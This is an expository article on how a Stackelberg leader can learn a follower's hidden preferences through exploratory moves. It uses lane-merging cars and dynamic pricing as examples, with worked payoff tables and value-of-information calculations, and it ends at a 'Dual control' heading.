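# Active information gathering in Stackelberg games

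## What is a Stackelberg game with an unknown follower?

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees that move and responds to it. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the model in 1934 for firms that compete on quantity, and researchers have since applied it to airport patrols, wildlife protection and road traffic. In the standard version, the leader knows the follower's payoffs and can predict the response to every possible move. Often, though, the leader does not know those payoffs, so the follower's response not only determines what the leader earns now but also provides evidence about how the follower will respond to other moves later. Active information gathering means choosing a move to get that evidence.

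A lane merge has all of these parts. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, describe a car approaching a parked fire truck while a second car occupies the next lane. The first driver can merge ahead of the second car or drop back and merge behind it. The second driver can keep going or yield. Merging ahead is better for the first driver if the second yields, but risks a crash otherwise. A considerate driver would yield and a driver in a hurry would not, but the two drivers may behave the same way until something forces the choice. Human drivers often force it gently by inching towards the gap and watching how the other car reacts. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, base a planner for automated cars on this habit. Before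 the full manoeuvre begins, the other car's reaction to a small forward movement shows whether it is likely to give way.

### What it means to lead

The follower's best response to a leader's move is the action that gives the follower its highest payoff against that move. The leader chooses its move knowing that the follower will play a best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the move that gives it the highest payoff given how the follower will respond, and the follower plays its best response to that move.

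The leader must be able to commit to an action, not just announce it. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates this with a game in which the leader plays Up or Down and the follower plays Left or Right. Writing the leader's payoff first, Up gives (1, 1) against Left and (3, 0) against Right, while Down gives (0, 0) against Left and (2, 1) against Right. If both players choose at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower plays Left and the leader earns 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down and let the follower see this, the follower's best response is Right and the leader earns 2. A promise to play Down would fail if it weren't binding, because the follower can work out that the leader would gain 1 by breaking it.

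The leader can do even better with a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to several actions (a pure strategy puts all the probability on one). If it commits to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. For this to work, the follower must see the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. A follower who saw the outcome would respond to whichever action came up, and the leader would average at most 2.

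When the leader's probabilities are exactly one half each, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. The usual convention, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, has the follower break such ties in the leader's favour, which gives the leader 2.5. If the follower broke the tie the other way, the leader would get 0.5. The leader can avoid relying on the convention by moving a tiny amount of probability towards Down, which makes Right strictly better for the follower and barely lowers the leader's payoff from 2.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, recall an earlier theorem by von Stengel and Zamir that a leader can come this close to the payoff from favourable tie-breaking in almost all games. They then prove that in almost all games the optimal commitment is unique, and that whenever it is mixed, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse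 off. This matters when the follower's payoffs are uncertain, because the leader then does not know exactly where the follower is indifferent and may choose probabilities on the wrong side of that point.

All of this depends on the follower seeing the leader's commitment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. Learning also depends on this condition, because the leader can interpret a response only if it knows which move the follower was responding to.

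No one assigns the roles of leader and follower on the road. Geary and colleagues simulated a lane change in which each car made its own assumption about who was leading. Each run had a limit of 10 seconds, which was also the score for a failure. When the cars agreed, they finished in 6.25 seconds on average if the merging car led and 4.87 seconds if the other car did. When both assumed that they were leading, the average was 9.89 seconds, and when both assumed that they were following, every run scored 10. Models with a fixed leader take it for granted that the cars agree on their roles, which is a strong assumption for driving.

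### One round or many

In a one-shot game, the leader moves, the follower responds, and the game ends. The leader may learn a great deal from the response but has no later move in which to use it. It should therefore pick the move with the highest expected payoff under its current belief, which is the probabilities it assigns to what the follower might want. What the move would reveal about the follower doesn't affect that choice. In the words of *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), "not much can be achieved in a single round".

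Repeated play lets the leader use what it learns from the follower's responses. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) considers a game of T rounds. In each round the leader picks an action, the follower responds, and the leader records both and updates its estimate of the follower's preferences. A move that earns little in the first round can be worthwhile, provided that some response to it would change the leader's later actions. The rounds need not be separate encounters. A driver who inches forward, watches for a second and then either merges or drops back makes two decisions against the same follower, and the response to the first can inform the second.

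In this set-up, the follower is usually assumed to be myopic and to have preferences that stay the same between rounds. A myopic follower gives its best response in each round without considering what that response reveals. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* does not assume fixed preferences. Each follower has a private type that may change from one round to the next, so the leader can learn how common each type is. In the lane merge, by contrast, the leader wants to learn about one particular driver.

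### Altruism as the hidden parameter

To learn about the follower, the leader needs some idea of what it doesn't know. The standard approach is to write the follower's payoff as a known formula containing an unknown number or vector, the hidden parameter θ. Chen and colleagues place θ inside the follower's cost function and assume that the leader knows the rest of the function. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, write the payoff as a weighted sum of known features, with weights the leader doesn't know.

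Driving offers a case with a single hidden number. Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, give the follower the payoff

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × the leader's reward,

where α, the follower's altruism, lies between 0 and 1. A follower with α = 0 ignores the leader's interests, one with α = 1/2 weighs both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 cares only about the leader's. The leader's own altruism is 0, so it simply maximises its own reward.

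This weighting comes from the 2020 paper, where Geary and colleagues contrast it with an older formula by James Andreoni and John Miller. In the older formula, a player counts its own reward in full and adds α times the other player's. Because α is capped at 1, a player can't care more about the other player than about itself.

There is some evidence that describing a driver with one number helps predict what they will do. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used Social Value Orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the two weights as an angle. They tested it on 92 merges by human drivers. Compared with a model that ignored interaction, a game-theoretic model that treated every driver as selfish cut the error in predicted positions by about 5 per cent. Estimating each driver's orientation during the merge cut the error by about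 25 per cent. Unlike an α between 0 and 1, the angle can also describe competitive drivers, who want to do better than the other car even if that leaves them worse off.

The 2020 paper adds an experiment in which 11 participants drove a simulated car alongside an automated one. Participants told to drive "considerately" consistently let the automated car go first, while those told to drive "as if in a rush" went ahead when the automated car was accommodating. This shows that people can drive as the formula predicts, but because they were following instructions, it is weak evidence of how altruism varies among ordinary drivers. In a further trial, participants merged behind the automated car when they believed it was more aggressive than they were, and ahead of it when they believed the opposite, although its controller was the same every time. Their choices depended on the other car's supposed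 altruism as well as their own, which the simple formula does not account for. Geary and colleagues propose a longer formula that includes both. It reduces to the simple one when the leader's altruism is 0 and the follower knows this, so assuming a selfish leader avoids the problem.

### The three-action game

Geary and colleagues illustrate the learning problem with a game small enough to solve by hand. The leader has three actions and the follower has two. Each cell of the payoff table gives the leader's reward and then the follower's own reward, before accounting for altruism.

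| Follower's response | Leader plays A1 | Leader plays A2 | Leader plays A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | (3, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| B2 | (−5, 7) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

A1 resembles merging ahead because the leader does well if the follower accommodates it and very badly otherwise. A3 is the safe move. A2 is what the 2022 paper calls a nudge, a move with modest stakes that prompts a response that reveals something about the follower.

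Against A1, a follower with altruism α values B1 at (1 − α) × 0 + α × 3 = 3α and B2 at (1 − α) × 7 + α × (−5) = 7 − 12α. It plays B1 when 3α exceeds 7 − 12α, which means α exceeds 7/15 (about 0.47). Against A2, it values B1 at 2 − 3α and B2 at 1, so it plays B2 when α exceeds 1/3. Against A3, it values B1 at 2 − 3α and B2 at 2, so it always plays B2. At α = 0 the two are equal, and the follower plays B2 because ties go the leader's way.

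Each switching point equals the follower's loss from choosing the response the leader prefers, divided by the sum of that loss and the leader's gain. Answering A1 with B1 lowers the follower's payoff by 7 and raises the leader's by 8, so the switching point is 7/15. Answering A2 with B2 lowers the follower's payoff by 1 and raises the leader's by 2, so the switching point is 1/3. Answering A3 with B2 doesn't lower the follower's payoff, so even a selfish follower does it.

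The switching points divide followers into three groups. The leader's reward appears in brackets after each response.

| Follower's altruism | Response to A1 | Response to A2 | Response to A3 | Leader's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | B2 (−5) | B1 (−1) | B2 (2) | A3 |
| 1/3 to 7/15 | B2 (−5) | B2 (1) | B2 (2) | A3 |
| 7/15 to 1 | B1 (3) | B2 (1) | B2 (2) | A1 |

A leader who knew α would therefore play A1 when α is above 7/15 and A3 when it is below, and would never play A2. Mixing actions would not help. To average more than 2, the leader would need the follower to play B1 against a mixture with more than three quarters of its weight on A1, and no follower with α below 7/15 would do so.

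The table also shows that a small error in the leader's estimate of the follower can reduce its payoff more than a large one. Bergerault and colleagues measure this loss by Stackelberg sub-optimality, which is the leader's best achievable payoff minus its payoff from the strategy it chose using its estimate. Suppose the leader thinks α is 0.5 and therefore plays A1. If α is really 0.9, A1 is still the best choice and the sub-optimality is 0. If α is really 0.45, the leader gets −5 when it could have had 2, so the sub-optimality is 7.

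Now suppose the leader does not know α and starts with a uniform belief on [0, 1]. A1 has an expected payoff of (8/15) × 3 − (7/15) × 5 = −11/15, A2 has an expected payoff of 1/3, and A3 has a certain payoff of 2. A3 is therefore the best choice in a one-shot game. But every follower responds to A3 in the same way, so in a repeated game, a leader who considers only immediate payoff will learn nothing about α and keep choosing A3.

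Responses to A1 and A2 carry information because each one places α on one side of a switching point. If the leader's belief is uniform on [c, d] and the response implies that α lies in [c′, d′], the new belief is uniform on the overlap, from max(c, c′) to min(d, d′). If α is 0.4, for example, the leader plays A2, sees B2, and narrows its belief to [1/3, 1]. It then plays A1, sees B2 again, and narrows its belief to [1/3, 7/15]. No pure action has a switching point inside that interval, so none can narrow the belief further. If α were 0.8, the follower would respond to A1 with B1, and the interval would become [7/15, 1]. Mixed commitments add other switching points, such as 7/12 for an even mixture of A1 and A3, so a leader who can commit to probabilities can divide the interval more finely.

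Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. It is minus the average logarithm of the belief's probabilities, or of its density if the parameter is continuous, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The entropy of a uniform belief over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width, so observing B2 after A2 in the example lowered the entropy by ln(3/2), or about 0.41 nats.

### A follower who makes mistakes

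Real followers do not switch so cleanly. When α is close to 1/3, the two answers to A2 are worth almost the same to the follower, and a distracted driver might give either. Quantal response captures this. The follower plays action B with probability

P(B | A, α) = exp(η × u(A, B, α)) / Σ exp(η × u(A, B′, α)),

where u is the follower's payoff with altruism included and the sum runs over all the follower's actions B′. The precision η is zero or positive. At η = 0 the follower picks at random, and as η grows its behaviour approaches the best response. Costly mistakes are always rarer than cheap ones.

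McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied this idea to games in which every player errs and expects the others to err, and fitted the result to experimental data. A Stackelberg game is simpler because the follower sees the leader's move and need not predict it. Bergerault and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that the follower maximises its expected payoff plus 1/η times the entropy of its strategy, so it gives up a little payoff to keep its behaviour varied.

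With a noisy follower, one response can no longer rule out any value of α. The leader uses Bayes' rule instead. It multiplies its belief in each value of α by the probability of the observed response under that value, and then rescales so that the total is 1:

b′(α) ∝ P(B | A, α) × b(α).

Suppose the follower's altruism is either 0.2 or 0.6, and the leader thinks these equally likely. The leader plays A2 and sees the follower play B2. If η is 1, the more altruistic follower plays B2 with probability 0.69 and the less altruistic one with probability 0.40, so the leader's belief in 0.6 rises from 0.50 to 0.63. If η is 5, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, and the belief rises to 0.89. If the follower always played an exact best response, the belief would rise to 1.

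Noise also means that A3 is no longer quite safe. With η = 1, a wholly selfish follower answers A3 with B1 half the time, and the leader's expected payoff falls from 2 to 0.5. A wholly altruistic follower still plays B2 about 95 per cent of the time, so the response to A3 now gives the leader some information about α.

In Geary and colleagues' driving simulations, the noise is instead in the leader's observations. The follower chooses without error, but the leader sees only how the other car moves and has to infer which action its driver has chosen. The leader scores the observed motion against each possible action, using an exponential formula of the same form, and applies Bayes' rule to the intervals between switching points. Watching the car for longer can clear up doubt about what its driver is doing. If the driver chooses erratically, however, the leader can't learn more until the driver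 faces the choice again.

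## Why is ordinary play not always enough to learn?

A leader who always chooses the move with the highest expected payoff still sees how the follower responds and can update its belief each time. This is called passive learning. The leader gives up no payoff, and the approach works in many games, but it can fail completely in the three-action game.

A leader with a uniform belief about α keeps choosing A3 and learns nothing, because every follower answers A3 with B2. If α is below 7/15, this does no harm. If α is above 7/15, the leader earns 2 in every round when it could have earned 3 from A1. It cannot notice the loss, because 2 is what it expected to earn.

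Whether the leader gets stuck depends on its initial belief. Let p be the probability it assigns to α being above 7/15. A1 then has an expected payoff of 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5, which exceeds the certain 2 from A3 only if p is above 7/8. A leader with p = 0.9 plays A1, and the follower's response shows in one round whether α is above 7/15. If it isn't, the leader gets −5 once, sees B2, and switches to A3 for good. A leader with p = 0.8 plays A3 forever, even though it thinks A1 has an 80% chance of earning more, so it never finds out if it was too pessimistic.

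Geary and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulated lane merge. Merging ahead earned the leader 3 if the other car gave way and −10 if it didn't, while merging behind always earned 1. The other car would give way if its driver's altruism was above 5/18. Under a uniform belief about altruism, merging ahead has an expected payoff of about −0.6, so a leader who considered only immediate payoff merged behind. This was the right decision when the other driver's altruism was 0.2, but the leader also merged behind when the altruism was 0.9 and it could have gone first. Replanning every 0.2 seconds for six seconds didn't help, because both drivers responded to merging behind in the same way. Geary and colleagues chose the payoffs to bring out this effect, so the simulation doesn't show how often real merges have this structure.

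### Two followers who look the same

Watching the follower's responses for longer cannot always make up for an uninformative move by the leader, even when the follower is noisy. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no matter which single strategy the leader keeps playing or how many responses it observes, no method of analysing those responses can guarantee a nearly optimal commitment with probability above one half. "Nearly optimal" here means a Stackelberg sub-optimality below a fixed positive amount that depends only on the follower's precision η.

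Their proof uses a game with two actions for each player. The leader plays Top or Bottom, the follower plays Left or Right, and the leader earns 1 if the follower plays Left and 0 otherwise. Suppose the leader keeps playing an even mixture of Top and Bottom. The follower is one of two people, P or Q, with these payoffs:

| Leader's action | P's payoff from Left | P's payoff from Right | Q's payoff from Left | Q's payoff from Right |
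|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Bottom | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Against the even mixture, P and Q both expect 1/2 from Left and 1/2 from Right. Each therefore plays Left half the time, and the leader cannot tell them apart no matter how many responses it observes. But the leader's best commitment against P is the opposite of its best commitment against Q. If η is 5 and the leader always plays Top, P plays Left with probability 0.92 and Q with probability 0.08. If the leader always plays Bottom, these probabilities swap. A leader who guesses wrong earns 0.08 instead of 0.92, and one who stays with the even mixture earns 0.5 against either follower.

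Since P and Q produce the same observations, any method of choosing a commitment is equally likely to pick a given commitment against either follower. No commitment is nearly optimal against both, so the method's probabilities of success against P and Q add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is no higher than one half. If the leader had played a different mixture, Bergerault and colleagues could have built another pair of followers who respond identically to it.

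The geometry behind this comes from the quantal response formula. When θ is the vector of weights on the features in the follower's payoff and the leader plays strategy μ, then for any two follower actions B and B′,

ln [P(B | μ) / P(B′ | μ)] = η × (ψ(B) − ψ(B′)) · θ,

where ψ(B) is the average feature vector for B when the leader plays μ. The left side is something the leader can estimate by counting responses. Each pair of actions therefore gives one linear equation in θ, and a follower with n actions gives at most n − 1 independent equations. If θ has more than n − 1 components, it can move in some direction without changing any of the response probabilities. P and Q differ in exactly such a direction.

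Playing a different strategy changes the average features and so gives new equations. The example has four unknown payoffs, and the even mixture gives one equation. By playing Top repeatedly, the leader would learn how much the follower prefers Left to Right in the top row, and playing Bottom would give the same information for the bottom row. The leader could then predict the response to every mixture, because the follower's preference against a mixture is the weighted average of its preferences in the two rows. The leader still would not know the four payoffs, since adding the same amount to both payoffs in a row changes no response, but it doesn't need to know them. Bergerault and colleagues call this weaker goal of learning enough about the follower to choose a good commitment strategic identifiability.

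In the three-action game, the leader fails to learn α for a slightly different reason. Against A3, the follower's payoff from B2 exceeds its payoff from B1 by 3α. A leader who knew the size of that difference could calculate α, but an exact best response depends only on the sign of the difference, which is the same for every follower.

The result says only so much about an ordinary payoff-maximising leader, because it concerns a leader who never changes strategy, and a payoff-maximising leader may change whenever its estimate does. In the game with P and Q, a leader who thinks the two equally likely expects 0.5 from every strategy, so it could try Top without lowering its expected payoff. In the three-action game, however, the leader has to accept a lower expected payoff to leave A3. The result is also a worst case, because the proof picks the two followers to suit the strategy. In simulated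 anti-poaching patrols, the method that Bergerault and colleagues designed to vary the leader's strategy improved on methods that used responses to only one equilibrium strategy in some comparisons, but only roughly matched them in others, where one strategy was therefore informative enough.

### When every move is informative

Chen and colleagues assume the opposite, that every leader action distinguishes the true parameter value from any other. In their model, whatever the leader does, the follower's responses would have a different probability distribution if θ differed from the true value.

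This is enough for passive learning to work. The leader estimates θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed responses most probable. Under the assumption, whatever action the leader takes, each new response lowers the log-likelihood of a wrong value relative to the true one, on average. Given enough rounds, the estimate converges to the truth. Chen and colleagues prove this for leaders who explore, but this step doesn't depend on how the leader chose its actions, so the same reasoning covers a leader who doesn't explore.

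In the simulations, the leader and the follower each chose a pair of numbers. Both had quadratic costs, and the follower's costs contained three unknown parameters. One leader minimised its estimated cost in each round, while another also gave some weight to gaining information. Over 300 runs of 100 rounds, the exploring leader got closer to the equilibrium action early on, and after 20 rounds its estimates varied much less from run to run. The other leader caught up later, and the two then performed about equally well.

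The assumption matters more than it seems to. In the quadratic game, the follower's response is normally distributed around its best response, and the size and shape of the scatter depend on the unknown parameters. A leader could therefore work out all three parameters from the scatter alone by repeating one action forever. This works only if the follower's errors have exactly the spread given by the quantal response formula. If the leader could trust only the average response, repeating one action would give it two equations for three unknowns, and it would be in the same position as the leader facing P and Q.

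The assumption cannot hold when the hidden parameter is continuous and the follower is an exact best-responder with finitely many actions. In the three-action game, the follower has only two possible responses, so its response cannot be different for each of the infinitely many values of α.

### A test for telling the cases apart

A leader does not need full identifiability, though. It only needs to distinguish between follower types that it would want to play differently against. The test for whether passive learning will work is whether those types respond differently to the move that maximises the leader's expected payoff under its current belief. In the three-action game, followers with α = 0.1 and α = 0.4 respond differently to A2, but the leader's best action against both is A3, so it does not need to separate them. Followers with α = 0.4 and α = 0.8 call for different actions but respond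 identically to A3, so the game fails the test as long as the leader's belief leads it to A3.

The leader has to apply the test at each belief it might reach, since a new belief can change which move maximises its payoff. Even when a game passes the test, the leader may learn slowly. This happens with the earlier example of a noisy follower whose α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. With η = 1, the less altruistic follower answers A3 with B2 about 65 per cent of the time, and the more altruistic one about 86 per cent of the time. If α is really 0.6, A1 has the higher expected payoff only once the leader's belief in that value reaches about 0.92, which takes a little over 20 rounds of playing A3 on average.

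With η = 5, both types of follower answer A3 with B2 more than 95 per cent of the time, and the leader needs about 40 rounds to tell which type it faces. When the leader plays safe, only the follower's mistakes reveal its type, so the fewer mistakes the follower makes, the longer the leader has to wait. If the follower always plays its exact best response, the leader never learns its type.

### Sellers who stop learning

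Economists have studied the same failure in pricing, where a seller leads by setting a price and each customer responds by buying or not. The hidden parameter is the demand curve, which gives the probability of a sale at each price. Because the customers change, the seller is learning about the population rather than one follower.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reduces the problem to two possible demand curves. In its main example, the seller can charge between 0.5 and 1.5, and the probability of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x (the steep curve) or 0.8 − 0.3x (the flat curve). The best price is about 0.78 for the steep curve and 1.33 for the flat one. After each customer, the seller updates its belief about which curve is correct and charges the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer. Firms commonly price in roughly this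 way, estimating demand from past sales and then charging the best price for that estimate.

The two curves cross at a price of 1, where half of all customers buy in either case, so a sale at that price is no evidence for one curve over the other. A seller that gives the flat curve a probability of two thirds will charge exactly 1, because the average of the two curves is then 1 − 0.5x, and the best price for that average is 1. Half of its customers buy, as it expected, so it has no reason to change anything. It earns 0.5 per customer, which is about 8 per cent less than it could earn if the steep curve is right and about 6 per cent less if the flat one is.

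A seller who starts with a different belief can still get stuck at two thirds. As its belief nears two thirds, its price nears 1, expected sales under the two curves become more similar, and each customer changes the belief less. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear demand curves the belief can never jump past this point. A seller who starts out thinking the curves equally likely is therefore certain to get stuck if the flat curve is right, because its belief would have to pass two thirds to reach the truth. If the steep curve is right, their formula gives the seller a one-half probability of getting stuck. Overall, this seller fails to learn its demand curve three times out of four.

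Curves of a different shape can avoid the trap. In a second example, two S-shaped logit curves cross at a price of 0.95. As the seller's belief in the second curve passes 0.54, the revenue-maximising price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The seller never charges 0.95, so its ordinary prices always carry information, and its belief converges to the truth exponentially fast. However, Harrison and colleagues found that examples with a trap were typical in the families of curves they tried.

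Deliberate price experiments solve the problem in the linear case. Harrison and colleagues tried two kinds and measured lost revenue in customers, so a loss of 7 is the average revenue from 7 customers at the best price. Without experiments, the loss reached about 27 after 500 customers and kept growing in proportion to their number. The simplest fix is to forbid prices too close to 1. When the seller stayed at least 0.2 away, the total loss levelled off at about 7, even over 10,000 customers. When the seller stayed only 0.05 away, it levelled off at about 40. Experiments that small lose little revenue each time, but prices so near the crossing point distinguish the curves slowly, so the seller has to continue for much longer.

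The other repair changes the price only when the belief is close to two thirds, when the seller charges a fixed test price instead. With well-chosen settings, the loss over 2,000 customers was 4.1 at a test price of 0.5, compared with 144 at a test price of 1, which gives the seller no information. Harrison and colleagues prove that for both repairs, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive, provided the test price is not the crossing price.

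Both repairs require the seller to know where the trap is, which is easy with two known curves and much harder with a whole family. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) studies a seller whose demand depends on two unknown numbers, such as the intercept and slope of a line. It shows that a seller who always charges the best price for its current estimate may never find the actual best price. If its prices settle near one value, the seller learns how many people buy at that price but not how sales would change at another, so it has one equation for two unknowns. The paper cites a 1974 proof by Taylor that this kind of pricing does find the best price when a linear demand curve has only one unknown parameter.

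Their solution keeps the prices spread out. The seller charges the best price for its current estimate unless that price falls within a "taboo interval" around the average of its past prices. If it does, the seller has to choose a price outside the interval. The interval shrinks as sales data accumulate, so the experiments get smaller and the price can converge to the best one. The seller doesn't need to know which prices are uninformative. The total loss grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of periods, so the average loss per period falls towards zero.

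A seller may also have good reason to stop learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller with a finite set of prices like a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. He showed that the seller is not certain to learn its demand curve even if it follows the policy that maximises its revenue over the whole future, with later revenue discounted. After an unlucky run of refusals at the better price, it may abandon that price and never collect the evidence that would change its mind. According to Harrison and colleagues, McLennan found in 1984 that the same thing can happen when the seller can charge any price in a range, and discounting is crucial to his result. Because later revenue counts for less, another experiment can cost more than the seller expects to gain from it. A short-sighted seller, by contrast, may stop at the same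 price without making that comparison.

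## What is an exploratory move worth?

Information is worth something to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain tomorrow, and rain would ruin a $500 suit. Going without an umbrella then has an expected loss of $50. *The Value of Information in War* uses this example to explain information value theory, which it credits to Ronald Howard of Stanford University in 1966. In this theory, the value of information is the expected gain from the better decisions it allows. If an umbrella costs $20, it makes sense to buy one without a forecast. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy it only if rain was coming, at an expected cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. A forecast that could only move the chance of rain to 5 or 15 per cent would be worth nothing, because the expected loss without an umbrella would be $25 or $75 and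 buying one would still be right.

The same calculation applies to a leader. Write r(A, b) for the leader's expected immediate payoff from move A under belief b, and b′ for the belief it would hold after playing A and seeing response B. The value of information from A is

Σ P(B | A, b) × max r(A′, b′) − max r(A′, b),

where the sum runs over the follower's responses and each maximum is over the leader's next move A′. The formula compares the best the leader can expect after seeing the response with the best it could expect before.

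In the three-action game with a uniform belief, A3 has the highest expected payoff before exploring, at 2 a round. If the leader plays A1, it sees B1 with probability 8/15 and can then earn 3 a round by repeating A1. Otherwise it sees B2 and plays A3 for 2. The average is 38/15, so the value of information from A1 is 8/15 for each later round. Learning α exactly would be worth no more, because the leader only needs to know whether α is above or below 7/15.

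A2 has no value by this measure. It tells the leader something about α, but the leader would play A3 next whichever way the follower answers. If the follower answers B1, α is below 1/3 and A3 is still best. If it answers B2, α is between 1/3 and 1. A1 would then succeed with probability 4/5, for an expected payoff of 1.4, which is still less than the 2 from A3.

### Why the value is never negative, and what it leaves out

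After seeing the follower's response, the leader can still play the move it would have played anyway. The leader's possible updated beliefs average to its current belief, so that move has the same expected payoff as before. Choosing the best move after each response therefore gives an expected payoff at least as high.

This argument assumes that the follower does not adapt to being tested. The leader may be worse off for nudging the other driver if the nudge annoys them and makes them less altruistic, or if they recognise the test and bluff. The result also holds only in expectation, under the leader's own belief. A leader with the wrong formula for the follower's payoff can misread a response and do worse as a result.

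The formula also leaves out the immediate payoff the leader gives up by probing. A1 has an expected immediate payoff of −11/15, which is 41/15 (about 2.73) less than A3's. This loss is roughly five times the value of the information in a single later round. With T rounds in total, the leader can use the information T − 1 times, so the net value of starting with A1 is (T − 1) × 8/15 − 41/15, which becomes positive at T = 7.

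Noise makes a response less valuable. With the earlier follower whose α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and precision η = 1, knowing the follower's type would raise the leader's expected payoff by about 0.24 a round. Seeing one response to A1 would raise it by only about 0.16 a round, because the less altruistic follower occasionally gives way by mistake and the more altruistic one occasionally refuses.

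### Solving the three-action game

The value of information as defined above looks only one response ahead. To account for everything the leader might learn later, let V(n, b) be the highest total payoff it can expect with n rounds left and belief b. Then

V(n, b) = max over A of [ r(A, b) + Σ P(B | A, b) × V(n − 1, b′) ],

with V(0, b) = 0. Each move is worth its immediate payoff plus the expected value of the updated belief with one round fewer. The formula contains no separate reward for learning. Information matters because the leader chooses its next move after seeing the response, and a sharper belief lets it choose better.

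The three-action game is small enough to solve this way by hand, using pure actions. Working backwards, we start with the easy cases, where the leader already knows whether α is above or below 7/15 and earns either 3 a round with A1 or 2 a round with A3.

After A2 and B2, the leader believes that α is uniform between 1/3 and 1. With one round left, the leader should play A3, which earns 2, compared with 1.4 for A1. With two rounds left, A1 is better. It earns 1.4 now and an average of 2.8 in the next round, because the leader will then know whether to repeat A1 or switch to A3. The total is 4.2, compared with 4 from playing A3 twice.

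Now go back to the first round, with a uniform belief on [0, 1]. The leader has three sensible plans:

- It can play A3 throughout and earn 2T.
- It can start with A1 and then play whichever action the response favours. This has an expected total of 27/15 + (T − 2) × 38/15.
- It can start with A2, switch to A3 for good if it sees B1, and try A1 if it sees B2. This has an expected total of 29/15 + (T − 2) × 38/15.

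| Rounds (T) | A3 throughout | A1 first | A2 first | α known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.00 | 9.40 | 9.53 | 12.67 |
| 6 | 12.00 | 11.93 | 12.07 | 15.20 |
| 7 | 14.00 | 14.47 | 14.60 | 17.73 |
| 20 | 40.00 | 47.40 | 47.53 | 50.67 |

Exploring is worthwhile only in games of at least six rounds, and when T = 6, only if the leader starts with A2. In longer games, starting with A2 beats starting with A1 by 2/15. But A2, unlike A1, has no one-step value, so a leader who looked only one response ahead would not explore at all in a six-round game and would start with A1 in a longer one.

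Starting with A2 helps the leader by screening out the followers against whom A1 would do the most harm for no benefit. One follower in three has α below 1/3. Against these followers, a leader who starts with A1 gets −5 in the first round, while one who starts with A2 gets −1 and never tries A1, a gain of 4. However, starting with A2 delays A1 against the followers who would have accepted it, who make up 8/15 of the total, so the leader earns 1 from them in the first round instead of 3. Followers with α between 1/3 and 7/15 accept A2 but not A1, which leaves the leader 1 worse off than if it had tried A1 immediately. Weighted by probability, the net gain from starting with A2 is 20/15 − 16/15 − 2/15 = 2/15.

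The margin is small because −5 is a fairly mild penalty. Suppose the cell for A1 and B2 were (−13, 14) instead of (−5, 7). The follower's switching point would still be 7/15, but the leader would lose much more from a failed attempt at A1. Starting with A2 would then be worthwhile from T = 8, and starting with A1 only from T = 14. The advantage of A2 over A1 would grow from 2/15 to 2.8. A cautious probe can therefore be worth making solely because it prepares for a bolder one, and this preparation is worth more when the bolder probe risks a larger loss.

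A leader who starts with A2 earns on average 47/15 (about 3.1) less in total than one who knew α from the beginning. This loss doesn't grow with the length of the game, because the leader learns all it needs to know in at most two rounds.

### When it is better not to find out

A leader who cares less about later rounds has less reason to explore. Suppose the game never ends, but each round counts for δ times the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. In the three-action game, starting with A2 is then worthwhile only if δ is above about 0.82. Below that, the best policy is to play A3 forever, even though A1 has a better than even chance of earning more.

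Like Rothschild's seller, this leader may fail to find its best action even if it follows an optimal policy. Much of the economic work on experimentation is about when someone who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn the truth eventually.

In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) studied how a single decision-maker learns about an unknown payoff function, first without noise and then with it. They found that local properties of the function, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the decision-maker ever reaches the true maximum. For example, if revenue changes smoothly with price and there is no noise, a seller can move the price slightly and see whether revenue rises or falls. Near a peak, this test loses almost no revenue because the curve is nearly flat. If the curve has a jump or a second, distant peak, the seller can't rely on such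 tests, because small changes around the current price may reveal nothing about revenue at more distant prices.

In the three-action game, none of the leader's pure actions is a small experiment. The leader's payoff from A1 jumps from −5 to 3 at α = 7/15, and even A2 yields 5/3 less than A3. With noise, small experiments can lead to substantial losses even when the payoff function is smooth, as they did for Harrison and colleagues' seller.

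### Dual control

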